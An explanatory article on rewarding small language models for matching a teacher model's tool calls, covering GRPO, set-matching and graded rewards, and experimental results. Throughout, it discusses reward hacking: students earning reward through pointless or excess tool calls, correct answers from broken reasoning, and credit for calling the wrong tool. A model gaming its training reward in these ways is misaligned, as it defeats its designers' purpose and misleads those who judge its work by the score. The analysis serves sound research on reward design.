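# Rewarding a model for using its teacher's tools: how the measure is gamed, how it misleads, and Goodhart's law for process rewards

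## Tool-using models and the rewards that train them

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many current models can also use tools. While working on a problem, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call. Outside software then runs the requested function and returns the result to the model as text. The function may be a calculator, a web search or a code interpreter, and it helps with tasks that language models do unreliably on their own, such as exact arithmetic.

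Large models use tools well but cost a lot to run, so developers try to pass the skill on from a large model, the teacher, to a smaller one, the student. In one family of methods, the teacher solves a set of problems, the student practises on the same problems, and the student earns a bonus, or tool-match reward, whenever it calls the tools that the teacher called. This reward is attractive mainly because it is easy to compute. A few lines of code can compare two lists of tools, but a student can call the right tools and still reason badly, and nobody has an equally easy and dependable way to check whether reasoning is sound.

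### A trajectory, step by step

Take a two-line problem. A school buys 48 notebooks at 37 pence each and pays with a £20 note. How many pence does it get in change? Suppose the model has a calculator with a separate function for each operation, like the twelve-function one that Choi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *MENTOR*, gave their students. A good attempt might run like this:

1. The model reasons that it needs the total cost, and then the difference between that and 2,000 pence.
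2. It writes a tool call: `{"name": "multiply", "arguments": {"firstNumber": 48, "secondNumber": 37}}`.
3. The calculator returns 1776.
4. The model reasons that the notebooks cost 1,776 pence, and calls `subtract` with 2000 and 1776.
5. The calculator returns 224.
6. The model gives its final answer, 224 pence.

A trajectory is the full record of the attempt, from the first line of reasoning to the answer. In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) write the part before the answer as a series of triples, (r₁, T₁, o₁), (r₂, T₂, o₂) and so on, where r is a stretch of reasoning, T the tool calls that follow it and o what the tools return. The model writes the r's and the T's but not the o's, so Choi and colleagues mask the tools' output during training. This way, training neither rewards nor penalizes the student for text that came from the calculator.

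### Learning from scored attempts

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model picks tokens with some randomness, so four tries at the notebook problem will give four somewhat different trajectories. A scoring rule assigns each finished trajectory a number, the reward. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine what it writes) so that high-scoring trajectories become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

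The simplest scoring rule is a correctness reward, also called an outcome reward, which gives 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. On the notebook problem, an answer of 224 earns 1 and anything else earns 0, regardless of the steps the model took.

A reward of 1 means little until one knows what to expect. On an easy problem a right answer is routine, and on a hard one it is worth a lot. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, handles this by training a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which drops the second network and compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. GRPO has since become a standard algorithm for this kind of training. For a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of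 attempt i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

that is, the attempt's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the trajectory more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Here is the calculation for four attempts at the notebook problem, with two right answers, one, and none:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
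|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The standard deviation here divides by the number of attempts, as in Qian and colleagues' formula. They also add a small constant to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero in the last row. A lone success is reinforced more strongly than a success that half the group shares. Real runs use bigger groups. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 attempts per question, and Choi and colleagues sampled 10. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the model and penalizes drift from a reference model, usually the one that training started from.

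With a correctness reward, every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. If the student multiplies correctly but then subtracts in the wrong order, the update makes both steps less likely. The update also makes nonsense more likely when the student writes it and then guesses the correct answer, 224.

### Why designers reward more than the answer

The last row of the table causes trouble in practice. When every attempt at a problem fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, however much computing went into the attempts. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, calls this advantage collapse. It is common in small models. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, trained three models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on mathematics and looked at the problems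 that each model solved less than 10% of the time at the start. Depending on the model, between 23.5% and 47.2% of these problems had no correct attempts in at least one of three training runs. Longer tasks can be worse. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model learning to shop on a simulated website earned a reward so rarely that GRPO had almost no signal.

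A reward for partial progress breaks the tie. If all four answers to the notebook problem are wrong but one attempt called `multiply` and `subtract`, a bonus for those calls lifts that attempt above the group's mean, and the model has something to learn from. But a positive reward is not always enough. Chen and colleagues also found that between 16.7% and 30.2% of hard problems were ones the models sometimes got right in training but still had not learned by the end. Even when each group of eight attempts was guaranteed to include a correct one, the models failed to learn some of these problems.

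Small models are also poor explorers when they have tools to hand. Choi and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter model with a 235-billion-parameter teacher and found that the small model called tools more often and solved fewer problems. It made invalid calls at a rate of 31.6%, against 1.7% for the teacher. When an invalid call occurred, its accuracy fell from 73.2% to 43.4%, while the teacher's fell by half a point. (Some of the small model's drop may come from harder problems, which would produce both more bad calls and more wrong answers.)

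In one example from the study, the problem defines t(x) = 3 − g(x) and g(x) = √x and asks for t(g(16)), which is 1. The small model reached 1 in three tool calls, then ran two unnecessary checks. It swapped the arguments in one and dropped a sign in the other, and submitted the last result, 5. A student like this gains little from using tools, and the students in that study used them less and less when rewarded only for correctness.

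Even if correctness rewards were plentiful, they would have another problem, because a right answer can come from bad reasoning. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a model had to find the volume of the region where |x+y+z| + |x+y−z| ≤ 8 and x, y and z are all at least zero. The correct volume is 32. The model described the region as a flat square, gave two of its corners negative coordinates despite the constraints, computed an area of 256, and multiplied by an unexplained one-eighth to get 32, which earned full reward. When the researchers had another model grade the reasoning in attempts with correct answers, the grades were clearly lower on the problems that their models never properly learned. Those grades depend on the grading model's judgment, but readers can check the errors in the volume example themselves.

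All this leads designers towards process rewards, which score something in the trajectory other than the final answer. *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several that researchers now use for models that inspect images with tools: a bonus for tool use in attempts that reach the correct answer, a penalty for too many calls, and a score for how well the calls fit a path of evidence taken from a teacher. Designers usually add such terms to the correctness reward.

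### Two ways to use a teacher

The older way to learn from a teacher is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the student to predict each next token in the teacher's trajectories. If the teacher wrote "first find the total cost" and then made a tool call to multiply 48 by 37, the student learns to write those words and then make that call. The training signal is dense because the student learns from every token, and the method works even for a student that would never have solved the problem by itself.

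The weakness of training on a teacher's trajectories is that the student learns from text it did not write. It learns to continue from the teacher's earlier steps, and gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. It can also copy the teacher's phrasing without learning the reasoning behind it. Qian and colleagues describe a model, fine-tuned on the trajectories of a model that reasons at length, which imitated cues such as "but wait" and still failed to reject an unsuitable tool.

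The alternative is to use the teacher's trajectory only for scoring. The student writes its own attempts, and a program compares some feature of each attempt with the same feature of the teacher's. For the notebook problem, that feature might be the set {multiply, subtract}. A student that words its reasoning differently, or multiplies 37 by 48 instead of 48 by 37, loses no reward. Choi and colleagues take this approach. Their teacher attempted a set of mathematics problems with the calculator, and they used the roughly 1,270 trajectories with correct final answers as references for rewarding students of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

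Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can also work together. A model that cannot yet write a valid tool call produces nothing worth scoring, and Choi and colleagues recommend a short round of fine-tuning for such models before reinforcement learning.

How much the student can learn from the reference depends on which feature of it the designer picks. Fine-tuning uses everything the teacher wrote, while a comparison of tool sets ignores nearly all of it, including the reasoning, the numbers in the calls and what the teacher did with the results. This leaves the student free to work differently from the teacher, but it also means the reward may be a poor measure of how the student got to its answer.

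### Proxies, reward hacking and Goodhart's law

The set of tools that a student calls is a process proxy, a measurable feature of the trajectory that designers reward in place of sound reasoning, which they want but cannot easily measure. Even a perfectly accurate record of the tool calls may not closely track how sound the reasoning is.

Reward hacking, also called "specification gaming", means earning a high reward while defeating the designers' purpose. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true objective. The term doesn't imply that the model intends to cheat, since training reinforces behavior that earns reward, even if the model found it by chance. Some designers avoid process rewards because of reward hacking. *BIRD-RL* (2026), which trained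 models to repair database queries, went back to rewarding only the final solution after proxy rewards led to hacking.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value once people optimize it as a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975. In model training, the decline is often gradual. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a proxy that tracks real quality early in training but stops doing so as optimization carries the model into unfamiliar territory.

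For example, emergency departments in England had a target of dealing with each patient within four hours. ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It* recounts how some of them kept patients waiting in queues of ambulances until staff could be sure of meeting the target, since the clock started only at admission. The recorded wait was a proxy for prompt care, and holding patients outside was the hospitals' equivalent of reward hacking. Once enough hospitals did this, people could no longer learn much from a good figure about how long patients had waited, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

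Suppose a student trained this way is given the notebook problem. It calls `multiply` and then `subtract`, as its teacher did, and gets the bonus. It may have worked out that it needed a total and then a difference, or it may have learned only that those two functions tend to earn the bonus on problems about money. The list of tools is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which kind of reasoning the student used. Even a correct answer wouldn't settle this, given what happened with the volume of 32.

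## How a tool-match reward is computed

Choi and colleagues put each finished attempt through three yes-or-no tests and add up the results with fixed weights:

$$R = 0.7\,R_{\text{correct}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{match}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{valid}}$$

The correctness term is 1 if the student's final answer equals the teacher's and 0 otherwise. Every reference trajectory ends in the right answer, so an answer that matches the teacher's is correct. The validity term is 1 only if every tool call in the attempt ran without an error, so the student loses the whole 0.1 if a single call fails.

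The match term is the tool-match reward, and here it takes the form of set matching. A program lists the distinct tools that the student called and the distinct tools that the teacher called, and pays 1 if the two sets are identical. A missing tool or an extra one brings the term to 0, while calling the same tool five times instead of once changes nothing. (The formula in the paper's main text compares sets of "tool calls", which could include the numbers in them, but an appendix makes clear that only the tools count.)

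The totals run from 0 to 1.1. A student that uses the teacher's tools without errors but gets the answer wrong earns 0.4, while one that gets the answer right but fails both of the other tests earns 0.7. A right answer therefore always earns more than a wrong one, even though the 0.3 for matching tools doesn't depend on the answer being right.

Only the ratios between the weights affect training, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Weights of 7, 3 and 1 would produce the same advantages as 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Testing each set of ratios takes a full training run, and Choi and colleagues did not search all the combinations. They watched the three terms during training and changed a weight when one term dominated the others or when tool use became erratic.

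Comparing the sets of tools to score the model takes negligible time. On a machine with eight GPUs, the researchers spent about an hour generating the teacher's trajectories, which they did only once, and about six hours on each reinforcement learning run.

### Other ways to compare two lists of calls

Set matching throws away most of what is in a list of calls, and a designer can choose to keep more of it. For the student (S) and the teacher (T), let C be the sequence of calls with their arguments, N the sequence of tool names alone, M the number of times each tool appears, and D the set of distinct tools. The symbol **1**[...] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Four all-or-nothing rules then differ only in what they compare:

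$$\begin{aligned}
\text{exact trajectory match} &= \mathbf{1}[C_S = C_T] \\
\text{ordered match} &= \mathbf{1}[N_S = N_T] \\
\text{multiset match} &= \mathbf{1}[M_S = M_T] \\
\text{set matching} &= \mathbf{1}[D_S = D_T]
\end{aligned}$$

Exact trajectory match requires an attempt to call the same tools as the teacher, with the same arguments and in the same order. Ordered match ignores the arguments, multiset match also ignores the order, and set match also ignores how many times each tool was called. An attempt that passes one of these rules also passes every looser one.

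Two more rules give partial credit for overlapping sets:

$$\text{F1} = \frac{2\,|D_S \cap D_T|}{|D_S| + |D_T|} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|D_S \cap D_T|}{|D_T|}$$

F1 falls when the student misses one of the teacher's tools or adds one the teacher didn't use. It reaches 1 exactly when set matching does. Recall falls only when the student misses a tool, so extra tools don't lower it.

Choi and colleagues trained students with each of these rules, using exact trajectory match as a baseline, and set matching gave the best results. They also saw problems with the other rules. Ordered match penalizes a student that does independent steps in a different order, and multiset match penalizes one that needs an extra call to the same tool. Recall doesn't discourage unnecessary tools, and F1 weakens the incentive to find the whole set.

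Qian and colleagues use a finer score, for training data in which each step comes with reference calls. They call it a correctness reward, but the thing it measures is the correctness of the calls, and the final answer plays no part in it. The score has three components. For tool names, it uses the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of tools the two sets share divided by the number that appear in either:

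$$r_{\text{name}} = \frac{|D_S \cap D_T|}{|D_S \cup D_T|}$$

The other two components look inside the calls. A program pairs each reference call with one of the student's calls. Each pair adds up to one point for the overlap between the two calls' parameter names, such as `minuend` and `subtrahend`, and one further point for every parameter whose value equals the reference value. The program chooses the pairing with the highest total, and rescales that total to run from −3 to 3:

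$$R_{\text{calls}} = 6 \cdot \frac{\text{points earned}}{1 + (\text{reference calls}) + (\text{parameters in them})} - 3$$

The denominator is the score of a perfect match. Qian and colleagues add a format reward of 0 or 1 for output with the required parts in the required order. They give the tool calls a much wider range of reward so that a model cannot do well on format alone. The minus sign has no effect by itself, because subtracting 3 from every attempt's score in a group also lowers the group's mean by 3 and leaves the advantages unchanged.

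Choi and colleagues present their baseline, exact trajectory match, as an adaptation of Qian and colleagues' score. But it gives no reward to a student that gets two of three calls right, whereas the original gives substantial partial credit. The baseline's results therefore show little about how the original score would have done in the same experiment.

The graded score is still in use. In *Teacher-Guided Tool Learning for Small Language Models via Bidirectional KL Constraints*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained students of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters with a checker that compares tool names, argument names and argument values. When an attempt scored below a threshold, they also had the teacher rate each token the student had written, and each rating adjusted that token's advantage.

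### Six attempts at one problem

The earlier problem of finding t(g(16)), with t(x) = 3 − g(x) and g(x) = √x, shows how these rules differ. In the solution that Choi and colleagues print, the teacher called `sqrt(16)`, `sqrt(4)` and `subtract(3, 2)`, received 4, 2 and 1, and answered 1. The teacher's set of distinct tools is {sqrt, subtract}.

The teacher hardly needed the calculator. It had already worked out every value in its reasoning, including the answer. It also sent all three calls at once, so the 2 in `subtract(3, 2)` cannot have come from the calculator. The calls served at most to check a finished solution, but a student on this problem earns 0.3 for using the same tools and loses the 0.3 if it omits one.

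We will score these six attempts against that reference. The failed student's attempt is from the 8-billion-parameter model that answered 5, and the other five are made up for comparison.

- Same calls: the student makes the teacher's three calls and answers 1.
- Pointless subtraction: the student calls `sqrt(16)` and does the rest in its head. It then calls `subtract(1, 1)`, ignores the result and answers 1.
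- Mental subtraction: the student calls `sqrt(16)` and `sqrt(4)`, takes 2 from 3 in its head and answers 1.
- Failed student: the student makes the teacher's three calls, then its two faulty checks, a `subtract` and an `add`, and answers 5.
- No tools: the student works everything out in its reasoning and answers 1.
- All twelve tools: the student calls every function of the calculator once, including `sqrt(16)`, `subtract(3, 2)` and `floor(4)`, and answers 1.

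| | Same calls | Pointless subtraction | Mental subtraction | Failed student | No tools | All twelve tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact trajectory match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordered match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiset match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set matching | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Qian and colleagues' score (−3 to 3) | 3 | 0 | 0.375 | 2.75 | −3 | 2.375 |
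| Full reward with set matching (0 to 1.1) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Qian and colleagues' score takes the most arithmetic. The reference has three calls with four parameters between them (one for each `sqrt` and two for `subtract`), so a perfect match earns 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 points. The pointless subtraction earns 1 point for tool names, 2 for parameter names and 1 for the value 16, for a total of 4 out of 8, or 0 on the final scale. The failed student wrote 4.0 and 2.0 where the teacher wrote 4 and 2. These count as equal in the table, but a program that compared them as text would give the failed student 1.25 instead of 2.75.

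With set matching, the student that pointlessly subtracts 1 from 1 on the calculator gets the full 1.1, while the one that does its subtraction without the calculator gets only 0.8. Yet the second student used the calculator better, because both of its calls produced numbers it needed.

The rules that count calls reject the pointless subtraction, but only because a `sqrt` is missing. A student that called `sqrt(7)` twice and then `subtract(5, 5)` would pass both ordered and multiset matching, because neither rule checks the arguments. Exact trajectory match would reject this student, but it would also reject one that made an extra call to check a result, even if the check was sensible.

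The failed student scores high for an attempt with a wrong answer, with 0.8 on F1, 1 on recall and 2.75 out of 3 on Qian and colleagues' score. It made all three of the teacher's calls, and its two bad checks lower these scores little or not at all. Set matching gives it 0, but this is partly luck, because the sets failed to match when the second check used `add`. If the student had used `subtract` for both checks, its tools would have been {sqrt, subtract}, and it would have earned 0.4 for the same wrong answer.

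The student that tried all twelve tools also gets full marks on recall. If recall replaced set matching in the full reward, that student would earn 1.1, as much as one that made exactly the teacher's calls.

The validity term is 1 if every call ran without an error, which is logically true when there are no calls. The attempt without tools therefore gets the 0.1 for validity, and its total is 0.8. A direct translation into code would give the same result, since Python's built-in function `all` returns `True` for an empty list. If a training program treated the empty case as invalid, the total would be 0.7. Taken alone, the validity term favors avoiding tools, because each call risks an error.

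The rules differ in how much of the list of calls they use:

| | Counts | Order | Arguments | Cost of an extra tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact trajectory match | yes | yes | yes | the whole score |
| Ordered match | yes | yes | no | the whole score |
| Multiset match | yes | no | no | the whole score |
| Set matching | no | no | no | the whole score |
| F1 | no | no | no | part of the score |
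| Recall | no | no | no | nothing |
| Qian and colleagues' score | missing calls only | no | yes | part of the name component |

The table has no columns for the results of the calls or the student's reasons for making them, because no rule uses either. Exact trajectory match comes closest to using the results, since a calculator returns the same number for the same call and a student that passes has therefore seen the results the teacher saw. But the match doesn't depend on what the student then does with them. The failed student went wrong when it chose among conflicting results, and only the correctness term in the full reward depends on that choice.

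### Arguments attached to the wrong tool

The student that called all twelve tools got 2.375 out of 3 on Qian and colleagues' score, although the teacher had used only two of them. Most of those points came from arguments. Because `floor` and `sqrt` both take a single parameter called `number`, the program can pair the student's `floor(4)` with the teacher's `sqrt(4)` and give it full marks for the parameter's name and value. The printed formulas don't make those marks depend on calling the right tool.

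*MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls this credit leakage. For example, when the only reference call is `sqrt(16)`, a perfect match is worth 3 points. A student that calls `floor(16)`, the wrong operation on the right number, loses the point for the tool's name but keeps the other two, for a final score of +1. A student that calls `sqrt(25)`, the right operation on the wrong number, loses the point for the value instead and gets the same final score.

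A call to the wrong tool can earn more credit when the reference call has more parameters. If the reference is one call with k parameters, a wrong tool with all the right arguments earns (k + 1)/(k + 2) of the points. With four parameters that is five sixths, or +2 on the scale from −3 to 3. Outside arithmetic, calling the wrong tool could do real harm. Functions for reading a file and deleting a file may both take a file path, so a model that deletes a file it should have read would still earn credit for giving the right path.

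Liu and colleagues' remedy is a gate on the tool's name. They compare a reference call with a student's call as follows:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0.4 + 0.3\,k + 0.3\,v & \text{if the tool names are equal} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here k is 1 if the two calls have exactly the same parameter names, and v is 1 if they also have exactly the same values. The program goes through the reference calls in order, pairs each one with the best unused student call to the same tool, and averages the scores. Under this rule `floor(16)` earns 0 and `sqrt(25)` earns 0.7.

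The gate changes the ranking of the six attempts. Mental subtraction now scores 0.67 and the pointless subtraction 0.57, so the more honest attempt comes out ahead. But the failed student scores a perfect 1. Calls that match nothing in the reference earn no credit and carry no penalty, so its two bad checks cost it nothing at all. (An attempt with no tool calls where the reference requires one receives a fixed penalty.)

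To compare the new gated reward with Qian and colleagues' reward, Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 4,000 examples. They tested it on two standard tool-calling benchmarks, API-Bank and version 3 of the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard (BFCL). When trained on all the examples, the model scored 66.67% on API-Bank with the gated reward and 64.32% with Qian and colleagues' reward. On BFCL, it scored 59.62% and 57.73%, respectively. The gap on API-Bank widened to almost seven points when the researchers added a curriculum, which picks problems near the limit of the model's ability.

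These comparisons do not isolate the gate's effect, because the two rewards also differ in how they treat extra tools and in whether they give partial credit for overlapping parameter names. A cleaner test would keep the gated reward's weights and remove only the condition on the tool's name.

The same paper has evidence on how much leaving arguments out of the reward hurts performance. With the curriculum in place, the model reached 64.15% on API-Bank when only tool names earned credit. Adding credit for parameter names raised that to 69.51%, and adding credit for parameter values raised it to 72.19%. Some of the gain may have come through the curriculum, which uses the same reward scores to judge how hard each problem is.

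### All or nothing

In *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues avoid leakage by giving no partial credit. The reward is 1 if the model puts its reasoning and tool call between the required tags and the call's tool name and arguments exactly match the reference. Otherwise it is 0. In one example, a user asks for market trends in the United States, and a call to the right function earns 1 with the country set to "us" but 0 with "uk". The model may list the arguments in any order, because a program reads each call as a set of named values before comparing it.

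Of the six attempts at the square-root problem, only the one that repeats the teacher's calls would earn a reward. The rule gives no reward to the attempt with the pointless subtraction or to the failed student, but it also gives none to the attempt that does the subtraction mentally. The model must write something between the reasoning tags, but what it writes there doesn't affect the reward.

Zhang and colleagues compared this all-or-nothing rule with two softer versions. One gave 0.2 for the correct format even when the call was wrong, and the other added a further 0.2 for the correct function name. On the part of BFCL that uses real users' requests, accuracy was 80.38% with the all-or-nothing reward, 79.64% with credit for format, and 76.61% with credit for both format and function name. The researchers attributed the drop to reward hacking, in which the model learns superficial features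 that earn partial credit instead of learning to make whole calls that work. That explanation is plausible, but they did not measure hacking itself. On BFCL's synthetic requests, the differences were much smaller, and credit for both did better than credit for format alone.

Liu and colleagues got the opposite result with the same 7-billion-parameter base model. Their all-or-nothing version reached 60.47% on API-Bank, behind both Qian and colleagues' reward and the gated one. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues prepared a pool of almost 70,000 training examples, while Liu and colleagues had 4,000. Partial credit also worked differently, since Zhang and colleagues' softer versions gave nothing for correct arguments in a call that was otherwise wrong.

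An all-or-nothing reward also leads to advantage collapse unless the model sometimes gets a whole call right. This fits Zhang and colleagues' own results, in which models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters gained little from the training and larger ones gained a lot. The argument for partial credit is therefore strongest for small students, which also have the most to gain from a teacher.

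## What the experiments with set matching found

To find out how a small student learns best from a teacher's use of tools, Choi and colleagues compared set matching with a reward for right answers alone, a reward for copying the teacher's calls exactly, and supervised fine-tuning.

The teacher was Qwen3-235B-Thinking, from Alibaba's openly available Qwen family. The four students were also Qwen models. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B are from an older generation, and Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B are from a newer one with more training in step-by-step reasoning. In reinforcement learning, each student went twice through the roughly 1,270 problems that the teacher had solved correctly with the twelve-function calculator. It made ten attempts at each problem each time, for a total of about 25,000 scored attempts per student.

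The researchers then tested the students on mathematics, function calling and retrieval. The mathematics tests were six sets of problems, ranging from college exercises to the AIME, a hard American competition for high-school students. For function calling they used version 4 of BFCL, which has 5,088 tasks. The retrieval questions required facts from more than one Wikipedia article, which the student could look up with a single search tool. The students had practised only with the calculator, so function calling and retrieval tested whether their training carried over to unfamiliar tools.

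### The main comparison

Here are the average scores on the six mathematics sets, in percent. "Exact match" adds exact trajectory match to the correctness reward, and "set matching" is the full reward, including its correctness and validity terms.

| | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Correctness only | Exact match | Set matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.70 | 3.17 | 6.69 | 6.95 | 9.89 |
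| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.37 | 36.34 | 38.62 | 38.94 | 40.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.32 | 22.48 | 26.13 | 26.64 | 28.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.12 | 41.47 | 45.19 | 45.77 | 48.26 |

The methods rank in the same order for every student. The teacher, which is almost thirty times the size of the best student, scored 52.06. That student came within four points of it, but had started only thirteen points behind.

Set matching also scored highest on the unfamiliar tools, but by smaller margins. It beat the correctness-only reward by about 0.6 points on function calling for all four students, and by 0.6 to 1.8 points on retrieval. It beat exact match by 0.3 to 0.9 points on function calling and by 0.8 to 2.0 points on retrieval.

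The mathematics score is a plain average of the scores on six sets, so an AIME set with 30 problems counts as much as a set with 500. For Qwen3-8B, two thirds of set matching's lead over exact match comes from the two AIME sets. If every problem counted equally, that lead would shrink from 2.5 points to 1.2. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same change would widen the lead from 2.0 points to 2.5.

Choi and colleagues probably gave fine-tuning less of a chance to work than the other methods. They fine-tuned their students with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, whereas in reinforcement learning they trained all of the student's parameters. For fine-tuning, they list a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, about a thousand times lower than is usual for LoRA, and a single pass through the data. With the batch sizes they list, a student would have received at most about 40 updates. The small gains from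 fine-tuning may therefore reflect these settings more than any limit of learning by imitation.

### Avoiding tools and making invalid calls

The researchers begin their case for set matching with problems that arose in training under two other rewards. With the correctness-only reward, the student gradually stopped using tools. With exact match, it kept using them but also kept making invalid calls, which fail to run.

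Small students often make invalid tool calls and recover badly from them, so an attempt that avoids tools may be more likely to end in a right answer. GRPO then reinforces the avoidance, which would explain the drift away from tools. Exact match discourages avoidance, because an attempt without any calls cannot match a teacher that made some. But it compares whole trajectories and scores them all or nothing, so a sensible call that differs from the teacher's gets the same zero as a call that doesn't run. This is a very coarse signal, and Qian and colleagues, whose reward Choi and colleagues adapted for this baseline, argue that coarse signals don't give a model the detailed feedback it needs to learn tool use.

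Set matching and the four looser rules the researchers tried (ordered match, multiset match, F1 and recall) seemed to avoid both problems. Students trained with any of these five rules used tools often and made far fewer invalid calls than the student trained with exact match.

But this comparison is confounded, because Choi and colleagues combined all five rules with the validity reward but left it out of the exact-match baseline. When they added the validity reward to exact match, invalid calls fell to nearly zero there as well. The validity reward therefore caused the drop in invalid calls, whether the matching rule was strict or loose.

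The validity reward did not stop students from avoiding tools, since an attempt without calls receives it automatically. Only the rewards that compared the student's calls with the teacher's kept tool use high. Heavier tool use did not improve Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score. The model scored 26.80 with rewards for correctness and validity, under which it used tools less and less, and 26.76 with exact match added, under which it used them heavily.

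### Taking the reward apart

Those last two scores come from an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each one contributes. Choi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six combinations of rewards:

| Rewards | Mathematics | Function calling | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 26.13 | 30.88 | 82.65 |
| Correctness, validity | 26.80 | 30.46 | 81.84 |
| Set matching, validity | 24.52 | 26.73 | 78.54 |
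| Correctness, exact match | 26.64 | 29.78 | 86.42 |
| Correctness, exact match, validity | 26.76 | 30.60 | 85.94 |
| Correctness, set matching, validity | 27.88 | 31.38 | 88.79 |

The alignment score measures how closely the student's overall mix of tools resembles the teacher's.

The third row has the lowest value in every column. This student earned rewards for using the teacher's tools and for making calls that ran, regardless of its answers. It learned some mathematics, scoring above the untrained model's 21.32. It barely improved on unfamiliar tools, scoring 26.73 on function calling and 14.21 on retrieval, against 26.38 and 14.05 for the untrained model in the main comparison.

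A student predictably does worse on answers when right answers aren't rewarded, but this student's alignment score is surprising. Because right answers earned it nothing, it had the strongest incentive of the six students to choose tools as the teacher did, yet its mix of tools was the least like the teacher's.

The table also gives a fairer estimate of what set matching adds. In the main comparison, the full reward beat the correctness-only reward by 2.5 points on mathematics for this student, but the full reward adds both validity and set matching. Adding set matching to a reward that already includes correctness and validity gains 1.1 points on mathematics and 0.9 on function calling. With the validity reward included, set matching beats exact match by 1.1 points on mathematics and 0.8 on function calling.

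### What the alignment score measures

To compute the alignment score, Choi and colleagues count how often each of the twelve calculator functions appears in all of a model's calls and turn the counts into shares. If P is the teacher's list of shares, Q is the student's and M is the average of the two, the score is

$$1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,D(Q\,\|\,M)}$$

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The score is 1 when the shares are identical and 0 when the two models have no tool in common. The researchers report it multiplied by 100.

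The alignment score differs from set matching, which checks each problem separately and ignores how often a tool is called. Suppose a test has two problems, and the teacher calls `multiply` once on the first and `sqrt` once on the second. A student that swaps the two tools fails set matching on both problems but gets a perfect alignment score of 100, because half of its calls still go to each tool. Another student calls `multiply` nine times on the first problem and `sqrt` once on the second. It passes set matching on both, but its alignment score is about 62 because its calls are split 90% to 10% instead of evenly.

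Repeated calls like these could explain the odd result in the ablation. Set matching never penalizes them, and when the reward doesn't depend on the answer, training does little to discourage them. This is a guess, which could be checked by reading the student's trajectories.

Choi and colleagues report a strong correlation (0.85) between the alignment score and task performance in the ablation, and take it as evidence that their reward improves both together. Most of that correlation comes from the two extremes, the student trained without a correctness reward and the one trained with the full reward. Among the other four students, the correlation with mathematics is only about 0.3, and the correlation with function calling is negative. Four points are too few to establish anything, but six points with two extremes are not strong evidence that resembling the teacher causes better answers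 either.

The alignment score is also close to what set matching rewards, since both depend on which tools the student calls and ignore the arguments and results. A student trained with set matching should therefore score well on alignment whether or not it has learned anything about when a calculation is needed. The researchers treat the score as a diagnostic and say that high alignment doesn't mean the student uses tools optimally.

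### Changing the weights and the matching rule

In a further experiment, again with Qwen2.5-7B, Choi and colleagues changed one weight at a time from the standard 0.7 for correctness, 0.3 for matching and 0.1 for validity. They also tried equal weights:

| Change to the weights | Mathematics | Function calling | Retrieval | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 27.95 | 31.52 | 21.08 | 88.63 |
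| Correctness raised to 1.0 | 27.69 | 30.94 | 19.92 | 86.71 |
| Correctness lowered to 0.5 | 26.84 | 30.75 | 20.22 | 88.21 |
| Match lowered to 0.1 | 27.32 | 30.51 | 20.04 | 86.43 |
| Match raised to 0.5 | 27.31 | 31.02 | 20.54 | 88.95 |
| Validity removed | 26.97 | 30.18 | 18.62 | 87.02 |
| Validity raised to 0.3 | 27.51 | 31.08 | 20.86 | 88.34 |
| All three set to 0.33 | 27.06 | 30.74 | 20.41 | 88.05 |

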